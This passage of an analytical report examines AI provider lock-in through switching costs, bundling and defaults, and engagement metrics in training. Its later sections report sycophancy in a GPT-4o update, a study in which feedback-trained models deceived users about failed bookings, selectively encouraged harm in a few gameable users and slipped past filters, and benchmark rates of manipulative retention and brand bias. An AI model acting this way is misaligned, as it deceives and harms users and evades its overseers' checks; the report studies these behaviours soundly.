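When a developer switches providers, the protocol preserves the connection to tools and little else. Someone still has to decide whether the new provider's agent may read the customer database or approve a payment. Models choose tools by reading their descriptions, so a description that worked for one model may need rewording for another. The protocol also doesn't cover the conversation state or the main prompt.

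### Moving one agent

The following example uses invented figures. An insurer has an agent that handles claims for broken car windscreens. It reads the customer's email, looks up the policy, examines the photographs and drafts a decision for an employee to approve. The insurer wants to move the agent to another provider. The table estimates the work in person-days, both by hand and with coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision.

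| What the insurer must do | By hand | With coding agents |
|---|---|---|
| Find every program that uses the old model, including suppliers' software | 5 | 2 |
| Rewrite the code that sends requests and handles tool calls | 20 | 2 |
| Reconnect six tools and set their permissions | 15 | 4 |
| Adapt the prompts to the new model's mistakes | 15 | 4 |
| Rebuild case histories from the insurer's own copies | 10 | 3 |
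| Have claims staff check the new agent's decisions | 20 | 20 |
| Complete the security and legal review of the new provider | 15 | 15 |
| Retrain the employees who approve the drafts | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 110 | 60 |

Coding agents could plausibly reduce the programming work of switching providers. *The August 2026 Deprecation Wave* (Vaughan, 2026) describes an OpenAI tool that converts programs from Chat Completions to the Responses API. The tool finds the old calls, edits them, runs the program's tests and submits the changes for review. OpenAI made it to move customers between two of its own interfaces, but a general coding agent can do similar work for a move to a competitor.

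At 600 dollars a day, the insurer's switching cost falls from 66,000 dollars to 36,000. If the new provider would save it 4,000 dollars a month, the move now pays for itself after nine months instead of 16.5. An insurer that expects the saving to last a year would have stayed before but will now leave. An insurer that expects a better offer within six months will still wait.

Some people might conclude that AI is dissolving the lock-in that AI companies create. If agents can do the work of migration for almost nothing, only context that a customer can't export, such as encrypted reasoning or memory held by the provider, should keep it from switching. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue more broadly in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that AI is driving the cost of carrying out measurable work towards zero, while the cost of verifying that work remains tied to human time and attention.

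The insurer's case supports the prediction about labour but not the conclusion about context. In the table, coding agents cut the first five tasks from 65 days to 15. The last three still take 45 days because people must check the new agent, accept responsibility for it and learn to work with it. None of those three involves context that the insurer can't export, so Catalini and colleagues' point about verification explains the remaining time better than the encryption does.

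The insurer can shorten the checking if it has prepared for a move. For example, if it has kept 2,000 settled claims with the correct decisions, it can run the new agent on all of them and have staff examine only the cases where the agent disagrees with the record. If that happens in 4% of cases and each takes 15 minutes, staff would need 20 hours, or two and a half working days instead of 20. The switching cost therefore depends partly on what the customer did before it wanted to leave. A second AI model could check the disagreements too, but Catalini and colleagues warn that models can share blind spots and so give false confidence.

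Cheap agent labour also adds to the work of switching. When an agent can build a new workflow in an afternoon, a firm builds many more of them, and it has to find, test and approve each one when it changes provider.

### The Pentagon leaves Claude

In 2026 the US Defense Department had to do all of this on a large scale. The case was close to a natural experiment because the department left its provider over a political dispute, not because it had found a better product. Anthropic had won a $200 million defence contract in July 2025, and Claude was the first model approved for classified military networks. Anthropic wanted the contract to restrict the use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, but the department insisted on being able to use them for "all lawful purposes". On 27 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a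 supply-chain risk and gave the military six months to stop using its products.

By then officials already knew leaving would be difficult. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) recounts an official's account of how defence leaders realised that Anthropic had become indispensable and that they might lose access to it.

A source close to Palantir, which hosted Claude inside the secure networks, told Scientific American that replacing one model with another was simple. The harder work was in Palantir's Maven Smart Systems, which the military uses to analyse intelligence and select targets. Maven contained many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, according to Air Force Times (2026). Palantir would have to rebuild parts of the software, and developers elsewhere in the department expected to lose agents they had made to search large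 amounts of data. Some staff went back to Microsoft Excel for work that Claude had been doing. Joe Saunders, head of the defence contractor RunSafe Security, said that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months.

The department was slow to start. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026) reports that in mid-March the department's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would need more than a month to begin moving away from the Anthropic products it was using in operations in Iran. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology* describes an order of 6 March that allowed 180 days for the removal, which would have ended on 2 September. A second memo restarted the 180 days on 2 April, moving the deadline to 29 September. The Air Force did not issue its own order, which was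 less than a page long, until 21 May.

Contractors had trouble identifying what they had to remove. Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) explains that software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that an application relies on Claude. Microsoft's Azure customers had a similar but smaller problem with workloads they had forgotten.

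On 10 September, 195 days after Hegseth's announcement, Under Secretary Emil Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also reports that he said the Maven work had moved "months ago" and that he expected the remaining classified work to move by the end of the month. If Michael's estimate is right, the department moved most of its classified work off a deeply embedded provider in about half the time that Saunders thought certification alone could take. But Michael had led the failed negotiations with Anthropic and had a strong incentive to describe the move as a success. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the ban (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

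The 195 days are a poor measure of the technical work, because part of that time went on paperwork and some staff deliberately moved slowly in the hope of a settlement. An ordinary firm wouldn't need approval for classified networks, but it also couldn't order its suppliers to cooperate. None of these accounts gives a total cost, so the case is better evidence about time than about money.

Smaller organisations reacted faster. Within days of the ban, ten defence start-ups had stopped using Claude for defence work and begun to replace it, according to their investor, J2 Ventures (Capital Brief, *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic*). This is a small sample from one investor, and starting to replace a model is easier than finishing. The departures were also forced, so they don't show how often firms change provider voluntarily.

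It is also doubtful that the department was locked in, because many of its staff thought Claude was better than the alternatives and wanted to keep using it. One contractor told Air Force Times that it "is the best" and that Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, gave inconsistent answers. By September, Michael was saying that Maven's users much preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Both may have been right, given how much the models changed in those six months. Switching was difficult, but Claude's usefulness could explain the reluctance to switch in March just as well.

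Little of what made the move hard was deliberately built by Anthropic. Palantir and the department's own staff had created the workflows, and the department set the rules for certification. Anthropic also let a large customer go rather than give up its contract terms, which a company bent on keeping customers would not have done. Claude had written part of the software that Palantir then had to rebuild, but people had asked it to, and any capable coding agent would have left similar software to rebuild.

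Michael called it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model", and the department now uses several. It still uses Palantir's Maven but has changed the models inside it. Having several models makes it easier to drop any one of them, but it strengthens the position of the company that connects them to the data.

Access to several models also doesn't make up for limited integration. One official told Vincent that, with a personal Claude subscription at home, they could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official did not blame the military's models. On GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified AI platform, staff couldn't build agents, reach the models through an API or connect them to their email. If the department adds those connections, its staff will get more done, but changing providers will take more work.

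## Bundling and defaults

Stored memories and custom software make it harder for people to leave an assistant they already use. Many people never look for an assistant, because one comes with software they already have. A company that owns an office suite, a messaging app or a phone's operating system can put its own assistant in front of hundreds of millions of people.

### How attaching a product works

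Companies attach an assistant to another product in several ways, which they often combine. Tying means selling one product only to buyers who also take the other. Price bundling means charging less for the two together than they would cost separately. Preinstallation puts an app on a device, or a button inside an app, before the owner asks for it. A default setting determines which assistant answers when the owner presses a key or speaks to the phone, and the owner can usually change it.

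Any of these can win over people who would have chosen something else. Suppose an office worker values her office suite's own assistant at 12 dollars a month and a rival assistant, which costs 15 dollars, at 20. If the suite's assistant were sold separately for 10 dollars, she would buy the rival, because it would leave her 5 dollars better off instead of 2. Now suppose the suite's maker includes its assistant and raises the price of the suite by 10 dollars. She can't work without the suite, so she pays the increase whichever assistant she uses. The rival would now give her only 8 dollars of additional value for 15 dollars, so she sensibly uses the assistant she likes less.

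Price matters less for consumer assistants, since most have free versions. Preinstallation and defaults can still keep users on free products because many people never compare the alternatives. The switching-cost rule assumes that users compare products, and someone who never does will stay even if the switching cost is zero.

### An experiment on defaults

The best evidence on how many people behave like this comes from web search. For *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) recruited American desktop users in the spring of 2024 and recorded their searches with a browser extension. The final sample was 1,461 people, 96% of whom used Google. The researchers randomly assigned the Google users to several groups and followed them for two months.

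Researchers asked one group which search engine they wanted as their default and showed them how to set it. A second group could earn a payment, usually 10 dollars, by using Microsoft's Bing for two weeks, and was then asked to choose a search engine. A third group could earn 10 dollars by making Bing their default for two days, after which the researchers left them alone. A control group, which learned only how to change its bookmarks, went on using Google.

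| What the researchers did with Google users | Bing's share of their searches at the end |
|---|---|
| Asked them to choose a default | 2.5% |
| Paid them to use Bing for two weeks, then asked them to choose | 22% |
| Paid them to use Bing for two days, then left them alone | about 40% |

These shares include people who turned the payment down. Of those in the third group who switched, 46% were still using Bing two months later, although changing back would have taken about a minute. When the researchers asked some of the people who had stayed why, 42% said they had forgotten to change back or that it was too much effort, and 38% said they preferred Bing. These figures suggest that roughly one in five of those who switched ended up on Bing through inattention alone. Using data from all the groups, Allcott and colleagues estimated that 34% of users never reconsider their default and that the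 cost of switching is negligible for those who do.

Defaults also keep people from learning about alternatives. Of the people who accepted payment to use Bing for two weeks, 33% kept it when asked to choose, while only about 1% of those who had to choose without having tried it picked Bing. Two-thirds of those who deliberately kept it said it was better than they had expected. Google's default position on Chrome therefore protects it mainly by keeping users from trying Bing.

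Asking people to choose does little, for the same reason. Allcott and colleagues calculated that a choice screen in Chrome would raise Bing's market share by only 1.3 percentage points. Making Bing the default on every browser would raise it by 39 points, but the average consumer would lose satisfaction worth 73 dollars a year, because many people who strongly prefer Google would stay on Bing. Starting everyone on Bing and showing a choice screen later would lower Google's share by 15 points and leave consumers about as well off as before.

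The experiment covered only desktop search, and its paid survey-takers were younger and better educated than the average American. Three of the five researchers had worked at Microsoft Research, a fourth had done litigation consulting for Google, and Microsoft supplied some of the data.

AI assistants differ from search engines in ways that both weaken and strengthen the effect of defaults. Few people in the search sample used a second search engine, whereas many of the assistant users in Zou's survey deliberately use several, so they have probably already tried the alternatives. But a person who uses a preinstalled assistant for a year without thinking about it will have a year of stored context to lose if they switch.

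### Copilot in Microsoft 365

On 31 October 2024, Microsoft added its Copilot assistant to the Australian home editions of Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel and Outlook. The annual price rose from 109 to 159 Australian dollars for the Personal plan and from 139 to 179 for the Family plan. A year later, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) sued. In *Microsoft in court for allegedly misleading millions of Australians*, the ACCC alleges that Microsoft told about 2.7 million subscribers on automatic renewal that they had to accept Copilot at the higher price or cancel. Subscribers could also move to a "Classic" plan with the old features at the old price, but they learned of it only if they clicked "Cancel subscription" and continued to the next page.

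ACCC chair Gina Cass-Gottlieb said that many people depend on the Office apps and have few substitutes, so they would not cancel lightly. On this account, Microsoft used people's lock-in to Word and Excel to sell them Copilot, and this could work even if they disliked Copilot or never opened it.

Soon after the ACCC sued, Microsoft wrote to customers offering them the choice to stay on their plan or move to Classic with a refund, according to iTnews' *Microsoft in damage control over Copilot bundling bungle*. Microsoft is still contesting the case, and the court had not ruled by July 2026. *Necessary Innovation or Hidden Choices* (2026), a summary of the defence by the Australian law firm Maddocks, reports that Microsoft doesn't dispute that its two emails and its blog post left out the Classic plan. Microsoft argues that software subscribers expect new features as they arrive, that Copilot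 is a brand for such features and not a separate product, and that Classic was a temporary offer for subscribers who were already leaving. It also points to a January 2025 post that did describe the Classic plans. Maddocks expects these arguments to struggle, because an ordinary reader of the emails would have concluded that there were only two options. Because the ACCC sued under consumer law, a defeat would penalise Microsoft for what it told people about the bundle but leave the bundle itself lawful.

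Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) opened a similar investigation on 27 July 2026. According to its case page, *Microsoft* (2026), the CMA has made no finding and will provide an update by the end of the year. Microsoft gave British subscribers Copilot free for the rest of their subscription period, then automatically moved them to the more expensive plan, according to Slaughter and May's *CMA investigates Microsoft over marketing of subscription plans*. This resembles what Allcott and colleagues did with their third group, because people got the new product free for a while and had to act if they didn't want to keep it.

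Subscribers seem to have accepted the higher prices. Microsoft's revenue from home subscriptions grew by 24% in the quarter to June 2026, mainly because it earned more from each user, and growth slowed to 17% in the following quarter as the price rise dropped out of the comparison. These figures show that people paid for Copilot, but not whether they used it.

Microsoft is now also using a default to sell more AI to small firms. It set charges for use beyond the Copilot Business subscription to be on by default from 1 December 2026. Millward (2026), in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings*, reports a default limit of 4,000 credits per user per month, which the reseller managing the account can change or set to zero. A firm is more likely than a home user to notice such a default because it will get a bill.

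### Meta AI in WhatsApp

Meta began adding its Meta AI assistant to WhatsApp in Europe in March 2025. It put a button on the main screen and built the assistant into the search bar, and users couldn't remove it. In July, Italy's competition authority opened an investigation into whether Meta was abusing its dominance in messaging. The authority suspected Meta of steering WhatsApp's users to its assistant instead of winning them on merit. It also warned that users might become functionally dependent on Meta AI, because the answers would improve as the assistant learned about them. This is the only one of the three cases where the authority's main complaint included the kind of lock-in that memory can create.

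In October 2025 Meta went further and changed its terms for businesses that message customers on WhatsApp, shutting out companies whose main product is a general-purpose chatbot. ChatGPT and Copilot were both available through WhatsApp at the time. Users can ignore a preinstalled button and message another assistant, unless the platform bans that assistant. Meta defended the change by saying that the chatbots were straining a system it had built for other purposes, and that people could find AI products in app stores, on websites and elsewhere.

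The Italian authority was not persuaded, and in December it ordered Meta to suspend the new terms in Italy while the investigation continued. The European Commission opened its own case that month, covering the rest of the European Economic Area. In February 2026 it told Meta that it provisionally considered the ban an abuse and intended to impose interim measures. Meta then offered to readmit rival chatbots in Europe for a year in return for a fee.

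Meta's defence has some force on lock-in. A WhatsApp user can install ChatGPT in a minute, and nothing in WhatsApp makes Meta AI hard to abandon. The loss to competitors is clearer, because they can no longer reach people in an app those people already use, and Allcott and colleagues' results suggest that many of them will never try a rival unless they come across it.

### Gemini and the American search case

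In 2024 an American court ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. Its payments of about $26 billion a year to browser and phone makers for default placement were central to the case. During the remedies phase in 2025, the Justice Department argued that Google was repeating the tactic with Gemini. A Google executive testified that the company had begun paying Samsung that January to preinstall Gemini on its phones. Google replied that the market for AI assistants was fiercely competitive, that it was not the leader, and that remedies for search should not extend to AI assistants.

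In September 2025, Judge Amit Mehta barred Google from making exclusive contracts to distribute Search, Chrome, Google Assistant or the Gemini app, but he let it keep paying for preinstallation and default placement. He also refused to make it sell Chrome. In December he limited default contracts to a year. Google appealed in January 2026, and the government appealed soon afterwards.

Under this ruling Samsung can put a rival next to Gemini on its phones but doesn't have to, and Google can still pay for Gemini to open first. The search experiment suggests that an unused alternative on the phone would change little if people didn't already know it. ChatGPT, however, is far better known than Bing ever was. UC Today's *Copilot’s Weekly Engagement Now Matches Outlook and Teams* cites estimates by the research firm Sensor Tower that ChatGPT had 440 million daily users in February 2026 and Gemini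 had 82 million. OpenAI reached that number without owning a phone operating system, a widely used browser or an office suite, so a company doesn't need a bundle to gain users.

### Whether reach becomes dependence

Copilot is the strongest evidence against the idea that distribution alone determines which AI assistant people use. Sensor Tower estimated that it had about six million daily users in February 2026, although an outside estimate may miss some use inside Word or Excel. A year earlier, Microsoft had announced that Copilot would reach most of its 84 million home subscribers, according to Subscription Insider's *UK CMA Investigates Microsoft 365 Copilot Price Changes*.

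The office version is a different test, because most employers have to pay extra for it. Copilot's full features cost 30 dollars per user per month at the list price, on top of Microsoft 365, though Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, says many buyers now get discounts of 20 to 40%. In January, Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft Claims 15 Million Paid M365 Copilot Seats* that customers had bought it for 15 million of 450 million commercial seats. By July the number had doubled to over 30 million, which is still only about 7%, even though nearly all of these employers already relied on Microsoft for documents and email.

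Many employees with a licence weren't using Copilot either. Between 20% and 30% of the roughly 20 million paid seats were active in a given week, or 4 to 6 million people. Digital Trends' *Microsoft pushed Copilot everywhere but barely anyone bought it* attributes the percentage to surveys of businesses, while IDM's *Copilot overhaul after weak global adoption* attributes it to an internal memo in which Jacob Andreou, who runs Copilot, told his staff that the product must "earn the right to exist".

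Use has grown quickly since then. In July Microsoft (2026) told investors that average weekly engagement with Copilot was on a par with Outlook and Teams, and that user satisfaction had doubled in three quarters. In October it reported that daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and more than fivefold in a year, but it didn't give the number of users. The memo's weekly figure is probably out of date, but nobody outside Microsoft can say by how much.

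Copilot was attached to Office throughout this period, so the bundle alone can't explain the change. The product also got better and cheaper, and large employers began to buy it for their whole workforce. This works much like a default for staff, who get an assistant their employer has already approved and connected to their documents, and who may never ask for another. But the early figures show that staff can leave even a paid assistant unopened, and they won't come to depend on one they don't use. The bundle made Copilot easy to find, but whether people came to rely on it depended largely on its quality.

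A bundle also takes effect before the model produces any output, which makes it the clearest example of stickiness that requires no agency in the model. The model may not benefit either. According to the *Q1 FY2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), 90% of Copilot queries go through a mode that picks a model for each task, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, promotes the mix of models as protection from dependence on any one of them. Microsoft can replace the model in Copilot without users knowing. Users who come to depend on Copilot therefore depend on Microsoft rather than on any particular model, much as the Pentagon still relied on Palantir after changing the models inside Maven.

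### AI inside software that nobody can drop

Bundling can make AI costly to give up even for people who hardly use it. Suppose a firm values its office software at 100 dollars a month per employee and the AI features in it at 5 dollars. If the firm can turn the AI off, it loses 5 dollars per employee by giving up AI. If it can't, it has to give up the software too, and loses 105 dollars. The extra 100 dollars doesn't depend on how useful the AI is, and an off switch would remove it.

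Microsoft has moved towards making Copilot inseparable from its home plans. Home users have been able to disable Copilot since January 2025, but they will find it increasingly hard to avoid paying for it. New subscribers can no longer buy the Personal or Family plan without it, and Microsoft says it will eventually discontinue the Classic plans, which exclude it.

Organisations still have more choice. Microsoft's new E7 licence combines Copilot with security products, a system for managing AI agents and everything in the cheaper E5 licence. The accounting firm EY has deployed it to 400,000 employees. EY could go back to E5 and keep its documents and email, so for now it can drop the AI, though it would also lose the other products that E7 adds. Dropping the AI may become harder as Microsoft merges the products. Nadella calls Copilot "the new OS for work", and the latest version has Office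 built into it, whereas Copilot used to be a feature of Office.

Staff also adapt to having the assistant. NHS England is giving Copilot to 505,000 clinicians and other staff after a trial in which, by Microsoft's account, it saved employees 43 minutes a day on average. If everyone saved that much, the total would be about 362,000 hours a day, or the work of some 48,000 people on a seven-and-a-half-hour day. The real saving may well be smaller, but if the health service came to plan its staffing around even a quarter of that total, turning the assistant off would leave a gap equivalent to about 12,000 people. An off switch wouldn't reduce that gap, because it would come from the assistant's usefulness, and buying for half a million people at once would only make it arrive sooner.

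The CMA is now investigating Microsoft's business software as a whole, including Copilot features that work with the Office apps, according to Macfarlanes' *Getting down to business*. It must decide by February 2027 whether to give Microsoft "strategic market status", which would allow the CMA to set rules for the company's conduct. A rule that customers must be able to buy and run the office software without the AI would deal with the 100 dollars in the example above, but it would not help a hospital that had already given the saved hours to other work.

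## How engagement metrics enter product decisions and training

Copilot's early trouble was that people who had it didn't go back to it. Companies watch return visits closely for that reason, and the numbers can affect what a model writes. Product managers may compare several versions of a model and release the one that people return to most often. Engineers may also include users' ratings in the reward signal. A company that only compares versions can truthfully deny that it trains for engagement and still release a model selected for it.

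### From return visits to answers

*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) is a New York Times investigation that drew on more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. According to Nick Turley, who went on to run ChatGPT, the company hired an outside firm in early 2023 to measure how often people used the chatbot each hour, day, week and month. Some colleagues asked why it mattered whether anyone used it. By April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure.

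OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, defended the practice, arguing that a return visit shows the product is useful enough to come back to. That is often true, but the metric counts someone who returns because ChatGPT answered a tax question well the same as someone who returns because he enjoyed being flattered.

Companies usually compare versions with an A/B test, in which randomly chosen groups of users get different versions. Suppose a company builds five versions for every update, and their daily return rates vary with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. If it always releases the version with the highest return rate, each update will raise the rate by 0.58 points on average, because the best of five is expected to be about 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. Five updates would raise a return rate of 40% to 42.9%, which means 7% more daily users from the same customers.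 The true gain would be smaller, because real tests are noisy and companies also look at accuracy and safety, but it would occur even if no one rewarded return visits in training.

Ratings work more directly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company combines reward signals from several sources, and that their relative weights shape the result. Imagine that a user shows the assistant a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.8 on the company's main measure of quality and 0.5 on users' ratings, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings have weight w, the total reward is

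R = (1 − w) × quality + w × rating

With w at 0.2, the candid reply scores higher than the flattering one, 0.74 to 0.66. If another change raises the combined weight of user approval to 0.4, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68, and training makes replies like it more common. Either change would look harmless to an engineer who tested it alone.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

In the spring of 2025, OpenAI was choosing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. Engineers had built many candidate versions, which they narrowed to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety, and OpenAI gave those to some of its users. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

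HH combined several changes, intended partly to make better use of users' feedback, memory and recent data. One added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI later concluded that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive flattery and agreement). It also found cases where a user's stored memory made the flattery worse, but no evidence that memory did so in general.

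Before the release, staff who specialise in the model's tone tested it by hand, in what the company calls a "vibe check". Accounts of what they reported differ. According to OpenAI, none of these testers explicitly flagged sycophancy, but some worried about tone and style and some thought the model "felt" slightly off. According to the newspaper, the team found HH too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user, and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI gave its account within days of an embarrassing episode, while the employees spoke months later, some of them anonymously. In both accounts, the company put users' positive response ahead of its testers' doubts.

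OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users immediately complained about absurd praise. ChatGPT told one user, who had jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", that the idea had potential. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday, it began restoring the previous version for everyone, which took about a day.

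The previous version, GG, was also one of the last couple of updates that Altman wrote had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI kept GG because it didn't want to lose the model's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation of the problem, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. That would help with users who enjoy flattery at first but tire of it within a month, though not obviously with those who go on enjoying it. One of the easiest measures of long-term satisfaction is also whether people keep coming back.

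OpenAI lists "usage patterns" among the things its A/B tests measure but doesn't single out return visits, so the claim that HH won on daily returns depends on the four employees' account. Neither account suggests that return visits were a reward signal. Most likely, ratings pushed the model towards flattery in training, and usage figures then helped the most flattering candidate through the final selection. A model protecting its own position might also be eager to prolong conversations, but here the reward explains that eagerness, which got HH withdrawn within days.

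The withdrawal is evidence against the crudest form of the engineered-stickiness explanation, since OpenAI gave up a version that had raised daily use. In August 2025 it made GPT-5, which flattered less and pushed back against delusional thinking, the new default, despite protests from people attached to GPT-4o. But in October Turley declared a "Code Orange". He told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year. That month Altman also announced that ChatGPT could again act more like a friend to users who wanted that. Nothing reported about the memo shows how far OpenAI went in training to reach its goal.

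### Training a model on simulated users

The year before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) had isolated the training half of this path in a controlled experiment. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that Meta had already trained to refuse harmful requests. The model talked with users simulated by other language models, and each conversation received the equivalent of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on these ratings, collected new conversations and repeated the cycle until ratings stopped rising.

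The study used four kinds of setting. In the first, a user confided a temptation, such as drug use, and rated the assistant well for supporting it. In the second, the user asked for a booking, but the booking tool always failed, and the user couldn't see the failure. In the third, users were deciding whether to try something harmful for the first time, and later gave better ratings if they had gone ahead and enjoyed it. In the fourth, users asked political questions that revealed their own opinions.

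Within a few rounds, the model encouraged drug use, theft and violence, played down the risks of harmful choices and agreed with extreme political views. In the booking setting, it told users that failed bookings had succeeded or tried to talk them out of the trip. These behaviors spread between related scenarios and sometimes between different kinds of settings. Manipulation can therefore appear in conversations where nobody rewarded it, without a motive of self-protection.

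In the confiding setting, Williams and colleagues made only some users "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval. Even when just 2% of users were gameable, the trained model learned to give them harmful encouragement while giving the other 98% sensible advice. Suppose that a harmful reply earns +1 from a gameable user and −1 from anyone else, while a sensible reply earns 0 from both. A model that treated everyone alike would average −0.96 with harmful replies and would learn to avoid them. A model that can tell the users apart averages +0.02 by giving harmful replies only to the 2%. Training can find that gain, but it is so small that a company watching average satisfaction could easily miss what had produced it.

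In the main version of that test, the background text included a hint that the gameable users were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The effect held without the hint, so other cues in the text were enough to produce it. Commercial assistants with memory have far richer cues about their users.

The researchers then tried to prevent the damage by mixing in standard safety examples, but these did little even at up to 75% of the training data. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but sometimes made the manipulation subtler. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to steer users away from booking at all, which is harder to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language showed little change in most of the trained models, and no difference from the original model when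 only 2% of users were gameable. Adding the safety examples improved the scores without removing the behaviour.

These experiments were simulations with a model that is now very small and old. The researchers found the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, but the largest of those had only 27 billion parameters. Simulated users are also a weak guide to how often real people reward bad advice, although the 2% result means that they need not do so often for the pattern to appear. When the researchers tried to train for rewards over as many as ten steps of a conversation, training became unstable and the harm did not clearly increase. A user's return the next week is a far more distant reward, so the effect of training on return visits, unlike that of training on ratings, remains untested here.

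Evidence from real people partly fills this gap. Irvine and colleagues at Chai Research, which runs an app of chatbot characters, reported in 2023 that they had trained a scoring model on engagement signals from users' conversations and used it to choose among candidate replies. In A/B tests with groups of 10,000 new users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Williams and colleagues also point to a concurrent experiment by Wen and others, in which training on human approval taught models to mislead their human raters about whether answers were correct. The GPT-4o update then showed a milder effect of users' ratings in a product with 500 million weekly users. None of these cases demonstrates the targeting of a small, vulnerable group of users. A company would have to look for that in the conversations of particular groups, because it would not show up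 in averages.

### Measuring the outputs

Outsiders who can't see how a company trains its models can still test what the models write. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on 660 prompts designed to draw out six manipulative habits. Three of the 14 (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) also judged all the answers, including their own, and human experts reviewed them. Two of the six categories bear on lock-in. "User retention" covers attempts to build a sense of friendship with the user, especially in ways that misrepresent what a chatbot is. "Brand bias" covers answers that make the developer's company or products look better than they deserve or competitors look worse.

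| Model | User retention | Brand bias |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 77% | 10% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 84% | 21% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 41% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 78% | 25% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 91% | 41% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 83% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 95% | 31% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 64% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 75% | 49% |
| GPT-4o | 84% | 63% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 26% |
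| Mistral 7B | 93% | 1% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 65% | 8% |
| Average | 77% | 29% |

The benchmark's "user retention" result does not measure whether users return, because the test had no real users. The prompts also encouraged the behaviour, so 77% is not the rate in ordinary conversation. The models ran without the instructions that companies add in their own apps, and all 14 are now several generations old.

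Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are explicitly designed to favour their developers' products, but the table can't show that the behaviour was designed. Llama 3 70B and Mistral 7B are among the three models with the highest retention scores, yet both are open-weight, so anyone can run them without going back to Meta or Mistral. A friendly manner may simply come from training on human writing and human approval. Brand bias is more likely to be a company effect, because it is high in all the later OpenAI models and nearly absent in Mistral's. But a model may also favour ChatGPT because so much of its training text does. Comparing the same model before and after the company's own training would distinguish between these two explanations.

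### What companies tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published rules against the outcome that Williams and colleagues produced. Anthropic uses the constitution it released in January 2026 to train Claude, and in it tells Claude not to flatter people or encourage engagement or reliance that doesn't serve their real interests. Reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection, so Claude may write code for someone who doesn't want to learn programming. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, whom people return to because the friendship is good for them.

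Reliance can meet that standard and still produce lock-in. A firm whose programmers gladly hand all their coding to Claude would, on reflection, endorse its reliance, but a shutdown would still disrupt it severely, and it would have to rebuild everything if it changed provider.

Since autumn 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, has barred them from pursuing revenue for OpenAI as a goal of their own, and from pursuing self-preservation or avoiding shutdown. These goals closely match the two explanations of lock-in that involve a motive. Under the Spec, models should also support users' ties to other people, even when a user sees the assistant as a companion. A ChatGPT model that disparaged Gemini to keep a subscriber would therefore break OpenAI's rules. The Spec does not prohibit OpenAI itself from using memory or pricing to make switching to Gemini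 harder.

Written rules alone have a poor record. The Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released HH. OpenAI later accepted that stated goals need strong tests, and it promised to let personality or honesty problems block a release even when A/B tests look good. GPT-5 was the first big test of that promise. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found it much better than its predecessor in simulated mental-health crises, but it still did poorly when people described feeling addicted to chatbots. Both companies' rules also cover what a model writes but not which figures product managers should use when choosing between versions. The choice of figures helped HH reach the public.

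### What eight states allege

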